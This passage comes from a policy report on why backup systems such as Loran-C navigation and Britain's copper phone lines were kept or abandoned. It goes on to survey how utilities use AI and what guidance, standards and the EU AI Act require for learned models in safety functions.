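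The claimed savings from ending Loran-C were $190 million, or about five years of running costs. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), an opinion piece from a foreign-policy institute, called that figure "dubious" because it left out demolition and site cleanup. Subtracting the $146 million for dismantling leaves $44 million, though the government would have had to dismantle the stations eventually. It had also spent $160 million over ten years on partly modernising them, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*.

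The official case for closing Loran-C was weakest on timekeeping. The closure notice said Homeland Security was still studying whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for precise time, so the government gave up the leading candidate before deciding whether it needed one.

### Rebuilding after interference grew

Jamming has since become much more common. King's College London's *Reflections on UK spacepower* describes the loss of satellite signals as routine in the Ukraine war and increasingly reported in the Nordic countries. A politician in South Korea counted 78 days of North Korean jamming in 2024 and 248 in 2025, according to *GPS Backup* (2026) by RNTF, an American group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS. But South Korean authorities said that jamming fell sharply in 2026, according to Kim's *North Korean GPS jamming along border has plummeted this year,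 data shows* (2026), although their monitoring equipment had also developed more problems.

China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea kept their Loran systems, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). South Korea has three eLoran transmitters, the minimum needed to calculate a position, and announced on 1 December 2026 that it would add three more on its eastern and southern coasts. It has not published a budget or schedule for them. Ships will also need receivers before the new transmitters can protect them.

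Britain's lighthouse authorities ran an eLoran service for ships until the end of 2015, when France and Norway closed transmitters that it relied on. In November 2025 the government committed £71 million to begin a national eLoran system, according to the UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. The government estimates that losing satellite navigation for one day would cost the economy £1.4 billion, about twenty times as much. This comparison overstates eLoran's value, because £71 million may not complete the system and a backup would prevent only part of the loss.

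The plan is for six transmitters, five of them at new sites. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) set targets of early 2028 for a first service and 2030 for the full one, but warned suppliers not to treat its dates as firm. The British military is separately developing a transportable version, due by April 2028. RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) quotes a government plan to send time to the national transmitters by satellite. Unless the transmitters' own clocks can keep them synchronised when that link fails, the backup will depend on satellites, as GPS does.

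The United States has made less progress. The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018 required the Department of Transportation to establish a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress funded it. The department tested commercial alternatives but didn't build the system. Its findings favoured a mixture of satellite signals, ground radio and optical fibre, as RNTF's *DOT report* describes. In November 2026 the Space Force hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide positioning and timing, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). This backup also depends on satellites, though they orbit much lower than those of GPS.

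Returning to the 2006 plan's 28 stations would cost $420 million before inflation, at the experts' price of $15 million per new transmitter. That is about three times what finishing the network would have cost. A modern design might need fewer stations. Some specialists would not spend the money on eLoran at all. Gene McCall, a former chairman of the GPS programme's independent review team, objected when officials discussed funding a GPS backup in the 2017 budget, out of concern that eLoran would take money from research into newer methods.

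### Why a copper telephone works in a power cut

A traditional telephone exchange supplies about 50 volts of direct current over a pair of copper wires. Lifting the handset completes the circuit, and the current powers the phone. Batteries and generators at the exchange maintain the supply when the neighbourhood loses electricity, so a simple corded phone still works, but a cordless one doesn't because its base station needs mains power.

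A digital line carries speech as data over a broadband connection, through a router that needs mains power. A home with full fibre also needs mains power for the box that converts light into electrical signals, because a glass fibre can't deliver a useful current to the phone. A battery in the home can keep this equipment running for a while, but calls still fail if the network outside has lost power.

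About 1.8 million people in Britain, many of them old or disabled, have a telecare alarm that calls for help when they press a button. Older models signal with audible tones, which digital lines can distort or delay, so these alarms may fail even when the power is on.

### The British switch-off

BT, which owns most of the copper network through its subsidiary Openreach, announced in 2017 that it would shut down the old telephone service by the end of 2025. It had good reasons. The exchange equipment dated largely from the 1980s, spare parts were scarce, and the engineers who understood it were retiring. Faults were becoming more frequent, so the service would have become less reliable even if BT had kept it. Most customers had mobile phones, and BT was paying to run two networks.

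The communications regulator, Ofcom, did not require BT to keep copper. In its 2018 guidance, it told providers to offer at least one way of calling the emergency services for a minimum of one hour in a power cut, free of charge to customers who depended on their landlines. In November 2021 Storm Arwen cut off power to about a million homes, some for more than a week. BT paused its switch to digital phones in March 2022, admitting it needed better backups, and resumed in 2023.

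Late in 2023, telecare alarms failed after Virgin Media, which has its own network, had moved customers to digital lines. The government called in the main providers, which signed a charter that December. The providers agreed to stop moving customers against their will until they could protect those customers, and not to move any telecare user without confirmation that the alarm would work. They also promised to check on customers already moved and to work towards backups that last longer than an hour. In May 2024 BT postponed the final switch-off to 31 January 2027.

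That date made 2026 the last full year for moving customers. BT also introduced a temporary service, intended to last until 2030, that lets some people without broadband keep their existing phones. In December 2025 Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for putting telecare customers at risk during its move to digital lines. Ofcom was enforcing rules that protect vulnerable customers, which a provider can meet without keeping any copper lines.

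### What both backups lacked

Nobody had a lasting duty to keep either system. The Coast Guard ran Loran-C, but from 1997 Congress gave the upgrade money to the Federal Aviation Administration. The Coast Guard's move from the Department of Transportation to Homeland Security in 2003 split the programme between two departments. Homeland Security then tried to transfer eLoran to another of its offices, but congressional committees objected. Parkinson's team had warned that there was "no one agency to claim 'ownership'" of the benefits. In Britain, BT had to provide a telephone service but could choose the technology, and the government treated the switch-off as the industry's decision.

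Charging the beneficiaries was just as difficult. Anyone with a receiver could use Loran for free, and no single group of users had enough at stake to pay for it alone. The $830 million bill comes to about $42 million a year over 20 years. The United States had roughly 300 million mobile-phone subscriptions in 2010, so a charge of 14 cents a year on each would have covered it, but no agency had arranged to collect it. Users would not have arranged their own backups voluntarily either. The Department of Homeland Security's *Report on Positioning, Navigation* concluded that industries are unlikely to adopt alternatives unless regulations require it or the benefits exceed the costs. Copper telephone customers did pay, but only for a phone line, so someone whose alarm depended on it paid no more for its resilience than a neighbour with two mobiles. Each customer who left also made the network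 harder to finance.

The third thing missing was a recent failure serious enough to change the decision. San Diego's lost signal caused an afternoon's inconvenience. When British telecare alarms failed, the copper network was still running, so the companies could halt forced moves and postpone the switch-off. The jamming that revived interest in eLoran became widespread only after the American transmitters had been shut down.

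## What kept these choices in place against cost pressure

The owners of Loran-C and Britain's copper lines gave them up when upkeep looked expensive. Other operators accepted comparable or larger costs to keep software, network links or touchscreens out of certain functions. The table lists the main cases.

| Function | Refused option | Who decided | Stated reason | Who paid | How long | How it ended or stands |
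|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor shutdown | Digital protection | Utilities, under NRC rules | Licensing cost and risk | Owners and some of their customers | About 40 years at Limerick | NRC approved Limerick's conversion in 2026 |
| Backup shutdown at Hinkley Point C | Software platforms alone | EDF and AREVA, pressed by HSE | The platforms might fail together | EDF and fellow investors | Since 2009–10 | Not yet in service |
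| Ukrainian substation switching | Remote control alone | Nobody, as far as is known | None | No known extra cost | Soviet era to at least 2015 | Crews used it to restore power |
| US reactor control networks | Incoming connections | NRC | Keeping intruders out | Owners | Since 2002 | In force, with fewer inspections |
| Launch-order network (SACCS) | Newer computers | Pentagon | It worked and was isolated | Taxpayers | 1970s to 2019 | Air Force removed the floppy disks |
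| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Decision by AI | US, Britain and France, then China | Human responsibility | No known cost | Since 2022 (China since 2024) | Promises stand, unverified |
| US vote recording | Paperless machines | States and a court | Nobody could check the result | Taxpayers | Since 2007 | Nearly all votes have a paper record |
| US destroyer throttles | Touchscreens | Navy | Controls were too complex | Taxpayers | Since 2019 | Refit apparently unfinished |
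| Loran-C navigation | Satellites alone | Federal government | Backup to GPS | Taxpayers | 1957–2010 | Government shut it down |
| British copper telephones | Phones needing mains power | BT | None | Customers | Until January 2027 | BT is closing it |

The American relays, the Ukrainian switches and the floppy disks survived mostly through inertia. Five of the other choices were deliberate and remain in place, while Loran-C and copper lost their owners' support.

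### Testing six explanations

If a condition explains why some choices lasted, it should be present where a choice survived and absent where one did not. The next table checks six candidate conditions this way. "Partly" means the condition held only for some owners or in a weak form, and a dash means there was no known extra cost to pass on.

| Case | Outside veto | Cost passed on | Narrow and cheap | Earlier failure | Easy to check | Hard to replace |
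|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US analog protection | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hinkley Point C backup | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Ukrainian switches | No | – | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| US reactor networks | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| SACCS | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear launch decision | Partly | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paper ballots | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
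| Destroyer throttles | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loran-C | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Copper telephones | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The explanation that best fits these cases is that an outside body could veto the cheaper option. Regulators, courts or election boards had that power at Hinkley Point C, on American reactor networks and in American elections. Nobody used such a power to save Loran-C or copper phone lines. Congress set conditions for closing Loran-C, but left the Coast Guard and its parent department to certify that they had been met. The Navy's throttles are the clearest exception, because the Navy reversed its own decision.

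A regulator with a veto uses it only to protect what it cares about. Ofcom wanted vulnerable customers protected, whichever kind of line they had, and the NRC wanted a diverse backup, which did not have to use relays.

The ability to pass costs on does not explain which of these choices lasted. Taxpayers funded Loran-C and customers funded copper, and neither survived. At Hinkley Point C, consumers will pay a contract price that rises only with inflation, so EDF and its co-investors bear any construction overruns, yet the backup is going ahead. Duke, which can recover approved investments from its customers, converted Oconee more than a decade before Limerick, whose owner sells power in a competitive market. Customers who cannot switch supplier can evidently fund a replacement as easily as old equipment. It is unclear how much of the cost of keeping relays reached electricity bills.

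Duplicating a function is affordable when it is narrow and rarely used, which helped at Hinkley Point C. But this doesn't explain every case, since voters use ballots at every election, sailors use throttles all day, and isolation at a reactor covers many systems. Rare use can also leave a backup with few people to defend it. Loran-C would have mattered most when GPS failed, and by 2010 it had few users left to argue for keeping it.

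Failures and attacks do more to start a reversal than to keep an existing choice in place. They preceded the return of American paper ballots and Navy throttles, although HSE and Germany's constitutional court acted without a prior failure or attack. Congress still did not require utilities to restore manual control after the Ukrainian blackout, and the telecare failures only delayed BT's switch-off.

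Nearly every case had a property that outsiders could check, including the two that ended, so this can't explain why some choices lasted and others didn't. Such a property makes a veto easier to enforce, and the launch promise is weaker without one. Even "contains no software" is ambiguous. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, count a device as digital if engineers used software to develop its logic, even if the finished device runs none. One example is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure with design software. A mistake at that stage can end up in every copy.

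They suggest also checking whether a tester has tried every combination of a device's inputs and internal states. Testing every combination is feasible only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has 2^20 combinations, or about a million, which would take about a second to test at a million per second. Adding 40 bits of memory raises the total to 2^60, which would take more than 36,000 years at the same rate.

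The difficulty of replacing old equipment explains much of the history of the relays and the floppy disks, but none of the five deliberate choices. Keeping equipment because it is hard to replace can still be expensive. Thomas and Scarola wrote that shared software failure was the reason some reactor owners had put off upgrades and accepted "costly engineering and maintenance efforts" to keep analog equipment. But they were discussing qualification, by which they meant technical and regulatory acceptance together. An owner who can't get a new system accepted also has to pay to keep the old one, so spending is good evidence of a deliberate choice only when the owner had a practicable alternative.

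One bad experience may have made utilities more reluctant to upgrade. *Business Case Analysis for Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control System Modernizations* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety upgrade at an unnamed American plant that took more than ten years and cost over $200 million, nearly a tenth of the original cost of one of the plant's reactors. According to the paper, the episode was still discouraging other utilities two decades later.

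### Research on profitable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has asked more broadly when people forgo a technology that would benefit them. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them.

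Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for what the world gave up:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power, in countries that blocked it, would have been worth $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic.

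The financial gains from going digital in critical systems were much smaller. Schumacher's illustrative figures put the net present value of digitising a two-reactor plant at $50–80 million over the rest of its licence. Even the lowest estimate for nuclear power is more than twelve times that amount each year. A reactor owner's decision to keep relays is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would turn down billions.

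Most of the cases also fall outside the project's definition. The Navy's own sailors died in the McCain collision, and leaders who start a nuclear war by mistake would probably be among its victims. Paper ballots fit better, because a miscount harms voters and losing candidates more than the officials who bought the machines. Hinkley Point C fits partly, since a serious accident would ruin the plant's owner as well as endanger its neighbours. With Loran-C and copper, the owners would keep the savings while other people bore most of the risk, and in AI Impacts' terms these were temptations that the owners did not resist.

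This suggests refining the veto explanation. In the five deliberate choices that still stand, the decision-makers either stood to suffer badly from a failure or answered to someone who could forbid the cheaper option. Neither was true of those who decided on Loran-C or copper. But the condition is not sufficient. American utilities had a great deal to lose from a reactor accident, yet most of them kept relays because of cost and licensing.

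In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Rick Korzekwa concluded that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when combined with enforceable rules. The cases here support his point about enforceable rules. Norms mattered for nuclear launch and probably for elections, but few people would think worse of a utility for buying a digital relay.

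Korzekwa also argued that regulators resist pressure partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely credit them when an approval goes well. Fingleton found the same in British nuclear regulation, which he said "punishes failure but cannot reward success". This helps explain why a regulator's veto can withstand cost pressure. The veto works less well when responsibility is divided, as it was for GPS backup. A government can also override it, as the recent loosening of American rules suggests.

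Past disasters featured prominently in AI Impacts' cases, and opponents still cited them decades later. Korzekwa could not tell how much the disasters had caused the restraint and how much they were just useful in argument. The nuclear cases are slight evidence that restraint doesn't require a disaster, since the NRC adopted its policy on shared software failure in 1993, a year before the Turkey Point defect was discovered.

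The largest difference is that reactor owners who refused digital protection did not slow the development of digital control, because other industries kept improving it. Korzekwa found that restricting nuclear power did slow its development, because builders had fewer chances to learn how to make it cheaper. The analog alternative to digital protection lost suppliers, so refusing became more expensive each year. Korzekwa's argument does apply to licensing. There were so few conversions that each American utility had little experience to draw on, which is why Exelon agreed to share the engineering documents from its upgrade with the rest of the industry.

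Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, collects a much wider range of examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet computer network. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a weapon. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than the self-interest of states and companies would predict.

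The motives he describes are as mixed as those in critical systems, and include cost, treaty commitments, bureaucratic rivalry and public pressure as well as fear of harm. In one of his examples, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. American utilities were somewhat similar in staying wary of digital protection after the licensing barriers had largely gone.

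Maas lists three features that seem to have helped actors hold back on their own: a long and uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Critical systems fit this list poorly. Digital control was profitable in turbines and feedwater long before it reached reactor protection, yet owners could still keep it out of that one function. BT alone controlled most of the copper network but closed it anyway. Public distrust mattered for voting but barely mattered elsewhere.

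The difference arises because Maas mostly studies whether a technology gets built at all. Heninger wrote in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. Digital control was already on sale everywhere, so nobody could stop it. Operators and regulators only tried to keep it out of a particular place, which an inspector could visit.

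### How much ten cases can support

Korzekwa said the biggest reason to doubt his cases was uncertainty over who could have captured the value. Maas called *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a second version of his essay, an initial primer, and said he did not yet think restraint was the right strategy for AI. He has listed about 160 candidate cases, but many need further investigation, and some may not hold up. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine, but the limits of batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

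The ten cases here raise the same doubts, and they are a much smaller set. They are well known, and six of them are wholly American. They are also not independent, because British and American nuclear engineers worried about the same kind of software failure and read each other's guidance.

A calculation shows how easily a pattern could arise by luck. Leave out the three cases of inertia, and count the launch promise as having a partial veto. An outside veto then correctly separates six of the remaining seven cases, with the throttles as the exception. An irrelevant condition, as likely to be present as absent in each case, would do at least as well with probability (7 + 1) / 2^7, or 6.25%. With six such conditions to try, the chance that at least one does so is:

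1 − (1 − 0.0625)^6 ≈ 32%

The veto explanation therefore rests more on the documented conduct of HSE, the NRC and the election boards than on its score in the table. A sound test would need a new set of systems, chosen before the tester knows what happened to them.

Selection bias may also affect the evidence. Maas argues that historians undercount restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. The bias may be the opposite for old equipment, because journalists write about floppy disks in a nuclear command network but not about a factory that quietly discards its manual controls. Loran-C is easy to study mainly because its supporters objected so loudly.

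Motives are the hardest thing to establish because official statements tend to give respectable reasons. Asking the engineers and managers involved would help. Chappidi and Singh (2026) took this approach to abandoned AI systems in *To Build or Not to Build?*, using a practitioner survey, an incident database and a review of published work. They found that organisations often stopped for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as poor data, cost or a change of priorities. A similar survey of utilities could show how many kept relays on principle.

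### What wears a refusal down

The first pressure to replace old technology is usually a shortage of parts. In the American Nuclear Society's *Modernizing I&C for operations and maintenance, one phase at a time*, a member of Dominion's project to modernise the Surry plant in Virginia said the relay protection system was "fraught with well-documented obsolescence issues". Hunton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that replacing an old system with an identical one could cost nearly as much as installing a more capable digital design.

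Early digital equipment ages too. The plant that Hunton and colleagues studied had a backup shutdown system built from logic chips that were no longer widely available. Hinkley Point C's hardwired backup may eventually have the same problem, because its supplier developed it for one plant and few other customers will share the cost of keeping parts in production.

Labour adds to the expense. At the same American plant, an operator walked to a separate equipment room four times a day, copied readings from analog gauges, checked them with a supervisor and typed them into a computer. Staff who do this work may welcome its end, because operators' support for older equipment depends on whether it makes their job easier. The Surry project member called the operations department "our number one champion" of the upgrade, whereas the Navy's crews had asked for their old controls back.

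When specialists retire, the industry loses people who can judge whether equipment is still necessary, as well as people who can repair it. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, reports a shortage of British specialists who understand both nuclear plants and safety arguments, after decades in which the country built few reactors. He had never seen an operator challenge the regulator over whether a demand was proportionate. Bishop works for a consultancy that sells such expertise, but Fingleton's findings on weak challenge from industry fit his account. Without enough specialists at both the regulator and the operators, the regulator may keep a requirement that no longer makes sense or drop one that is still needed.

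New investment can also end a refusal. Limerick's conversion is part of a $5.1 billion programme in which Constellation plans to preserve nearly 5,100 megawatts of capacity in Pennsylvania and add 1,200 more. An owner that expects to run a reactor for decades has more time to recover the cost of replacing its relays than one considering closing it.

Reforms aimed at cheaper construction put pressure on the veto. According to the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*, Fingleton's taskforce made 47 recommendations to speed up projects, cut costs and strengthen safety. In the United States, the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Changes this broad can alter what a regulator may demand of every safety system at once. The next design could then omit a hardwired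 backup even though no one had argued that it was unnecessary.

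## Where AI already works in critical systems and what the rules forbid

AI can enter a plant with little debate, as a feature of equipment the operator was buying anyway. By the end of 2026, power and water companies were using machine-learned models to forecast and plan maintenance, to advise control rooms and, in some documented cases, to adjust equipment automatically. No reactor owner has publicly reported using one to trip a reactor. This pattern is due more to operators' caution than to law, because the main rules only set conditions for learned models or advise against some uses.

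### How a learned model differs from ordinary automation

In ordinary automation, an engineer writes the rules. A controller might start a pump whenever a tank falls below two metres, and anyone who reads the program can see why the pump started. The developer of a learned model instead supplies years of readings, and training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. The resulting rule may be too complicated for a person to follow.

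Official definitions often blur this difference. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight partner agencies co-wrote, defines AI broadly enough to include ladder logic (the relay-like programs in industrial controllers) and some safety shutdown systems. By that definition, power plants have used AI for decades. The agencies therefore aimed their advice mainly at machine learning, large language models and AI agents (programs that can act on their own).

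The trip computers at Arkansas Nuclear One were ordinary automation in this sense, because engineers had supplied their equations. Language models are at the other extreme. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so a model that answers a test correctly may answer it differently the next time.

### Forecasting and maintenance

The most common uses of AI leave decisions to staff. In 2019 National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system, reported that machine learning had improved its day-ahead forecasts of solar power by about a third. Its control room used such forecasts to decide how much other generation to keep ready. A bad forecast can raise costs or leave the grid short of power, but it can't open a breaker. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials describe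 AI's use in finding weak points in the grid and modelling how critical systems depend on one another.

The best-known AI deployment in nuclear power is a search tool. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would install a generative AI system from the start-up Atomic Canyon at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The system helps staff search the plant's enormous archive of technical documents and has no role in running the reactors. In the water sector, the English utility Wessex Water has used software from StormHarvester to predict how full a sewer should be after rain. If the level is higher than predicted, the software warns staff of a possible blockage.

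Even an accurate model can give mostly false warnings of this kind when failures are rare. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps every week and one is about to fail. The model detects 95% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On average, it raises about ten false alarms and 0.95 true ones each week, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. For this reason, the joint guidance tells operators to compare false alarms with the true rate of faults. Staff who inspect ten healthy pumps for every faulty one may stop inspecting the pumps the model flags.

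### Advice to the control room

Vistra, an American power company, built a neural network with the consultancy McKinsey to make its gas and coal plants more efficient. According to McKinsey, the model learned from two years of data at a plant in Odessa, Texas, and recommended new settings to operators every half hour. Vistra later extended it to much of its fleet, where it improved efficiency by about 1% on average. A person still enters the settings, but a company whose operators follow nearly every recommendation could not claim to be abstaining from AI in that function.

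Language models have begun to reach grid control rooms too. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would pilot Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI that analyses reports of planned outages. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses of AI among American infrastructure operators, from dashboards that supplement SCADA to real-time load management. The most recent use it mentions is decision support from several AI agents working together, but the list doesn't show how common each use is.

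### Automatic control and protection

Machine-learning models have controlled parts of power plants for about twenty years. In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Energy helped pay for neural-network software at the Baldwin coal plant in Illinois. The software learned how fuel and air settings affected efficiency and pollution, then adjusted them through the plant's ordinary control system. More recently, Tesla's Autobidder has used price forecasts to decide when to charge and discharge grid batteries, including the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. K-water, a South Korean state company, uses AI to set chemical doses automatically at its Hwaseong water treatment plant.

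All three models take control actions, but only within limits that other equipment can enforce. A coal boiler has separate protection that cuts off the fuel if the flame goes out, and a battery has its own limits on current and temperature. There is no comparable public example of a learned model controlling a commercial reactor's power.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that fully automatic AI suits tasks where people are physically too slow, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds or stopping a failure from spreading across a grid, provided it has safety limits and a fallback. The need for speed is a good reason to automate, but it doesn't alone justify a learned model, because ordinary protective relays already disconnect lines and customers within a fraction of a second. To justify its use, a learned model would also have to recognise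 dangers that fixed settings miss, and it has the least data on rare failures.

The same objection is stronger for reactor protection. Limerick's new digital system and the computers planned for Hinkley Point C run conventional programs, not machine-learning models.

### The 2025 joint guidance

CISA and its partners, from seven countries, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. They sort AI by its position in a plant. They expect mostly predictive models at the bottom, in sensors, controllers and supervisory systems. Language models normally belong at the top, in business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

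The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information. For other AI, they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, security executive Diana Kelley summarised this as treating AI as an adviser, not a controller. Her summary is slightly stricter than the guidance, whose examples of established and potential uses include local controllers that run small learned models to balance loads or maintain a safe state.

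The recommended network design favours using AI for advice rather than control more strongly. In this design, operators push data out of the control network to the AI system, preferably through one-way transfers, without giving that system lasting access back in. A model outside this boundary can't send commands to equipment, so a person has to relay its advice. An operator who wants a model to control equipment directly must place it inside the control network or open a path into that network.

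The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check a model's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or the sound and feel of a machine, and keeping a way to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation. Only 15% of respondents to this year's SANS survey were fully confident that they could operate manually for 48 hours. For many companies, keeping a manual fallback would therefore mean rebuilding manual skills as well as preserving them.

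Suppliers may introduce AI before an operator has decided whether to use it. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to demand details of any AI in a product and the ability to switch it off. Kelley writes that suppliers are adding such features to other business software without clearly disclosing them, and an operator can hardly refuse a feature it doesn't know about. Robert M. Lee, who co-wrote the report on the Ukrainian blackout and now runs the security company Dragos, warned that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their control networks (Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Dragos sells such monitoring.

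All of this advice is voluntary, and one part would be hard to follow in a protection system. The agencies recommend updating models regularly, because a model becomes less accurate as equipment ages and processes change. But each update restarts the roughly three weeks of testing needed to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, so a model retrained every month would be under test most of the time.

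### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document them, make them robust, design them so that people can oversee them, and monitor them after sale. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation.

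The main question for an operator is what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

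Draft guidelines from the European Commission illustrate the boundary with examples that it may still update. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises those for infrastructure, including these:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand, where other systems handle safety |
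| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Suggesting better traffic flow without changing anything |
| Data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |

Whether a model is high-risk doesn't depend only on whether it acts or advises. A grid monitor may only raise an alarm and still be high-risk, because it protects the system. A model that sets pump speeds to save electricity acts directly on equipment, but its supplier could argue that it is optimisation and therefore not high-risk. The second legal test should still make it high-risk if a wrong speed could burst a main. The draft guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald describes them, concentrate on direct protection and seem to give that test less weight.

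The infrastructure rules also apply only to companies that a government has designated as "critical entities". A smaller utility could therefore use the same model without these duties.

The duties also do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for infrastructure was August 2026. It was delayed partly because the European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would show suppliers how to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

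The Act does not apply to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private electricity company could therefore install a model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Retraining the model could end this exemption if it counts as a significant change.

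### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems outside specialised industries. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and a level 3 function must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The 2010 edition classes AI used for fault correction as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, but engineers may still use it if they justify the choice and agree it with the safety assessor. That entry covers only fault correction. A learned model that performs the safety function itself faces a broader obstacle, because engineers are expected to specify the software's behaviour and trace each requirement through design and testing.

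ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, deals with learned models more directly. It classifies uses of AI by how closely the AI is tied to the safety function. These range from a model that makes decisions within that function to one that ordinary equipment separates from it so that the model can't affect safety. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It is guidance and imposes no requirements.

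According to Sharma and Pursiainen, one arrangement it covers is to put safety functions without AI around equipment that AI controls. At a waterworks, a learned model might choose the chlorine dose while a fixed limiter stops the pump from exceeding a safe maximum. The engineers then have to prove that the limiter works, which is much easier than proving the model safe. The limiter can't help if the model gives too little chlorine, so the plant also needs a minimum or a separate alarm. If the safe range changes with the quality of the incoming water, a simple limiter may not be enough.

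A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control from it in time, and how the system reacts to uncertainty. Like the technical report, it binds an operator only if a regulator or contract requires it.

### Nuclear regulators

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which creates no new requirements. They judge a proposed use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person. A document search tool ranks low on both, while a model that could trip a reactor by itself ranks high. The regulators expect established principles of safety engineering to apply to AI, and they discuss human factors, system design, maintenance over the model's life and the safety case.

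The NRC had already set out a similar scale in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. The scale ranges from no AI, to models that assist human decisions, to machines that decide under human supervision, to machines that decide without human intervention. It helps the agency prepare for applications and doesn't forbid the highest level.

The binding rules are those that apply to any safety system. In the United States, a learned model in a protection system would fall under the policy on shared software failure, so an applicant would probably need a backup of a different design. NRC rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, but plants have long used automatic control under that rule, so it doesn't clearly exclude a learned model. In Britain, a claim that a learned model would very rarely fail would face at least as much doubt as similar claims about conventional software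 did at Hinkley Point C.

### Bans, conditions and advice

| Rule or document | Status | Effect on learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Advice | Keep language models out of safety decisions and limit active control |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure provisions | Conditions, from December 2027 | Safety components need documentation, monitoring and human oversight |
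| IEC 61508 (2010) | Conditions, where a regulator or contract applies it | AI fault correction needs special justification at levels 2 to 4 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 8200 | Advice | Surround AI with ordinary safety functions and let people take over |
| US, British and Canadian nuclear safety rules | Conditions | A model must meet the same safety requirements as other equipment |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | Advice | Weigh the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy |

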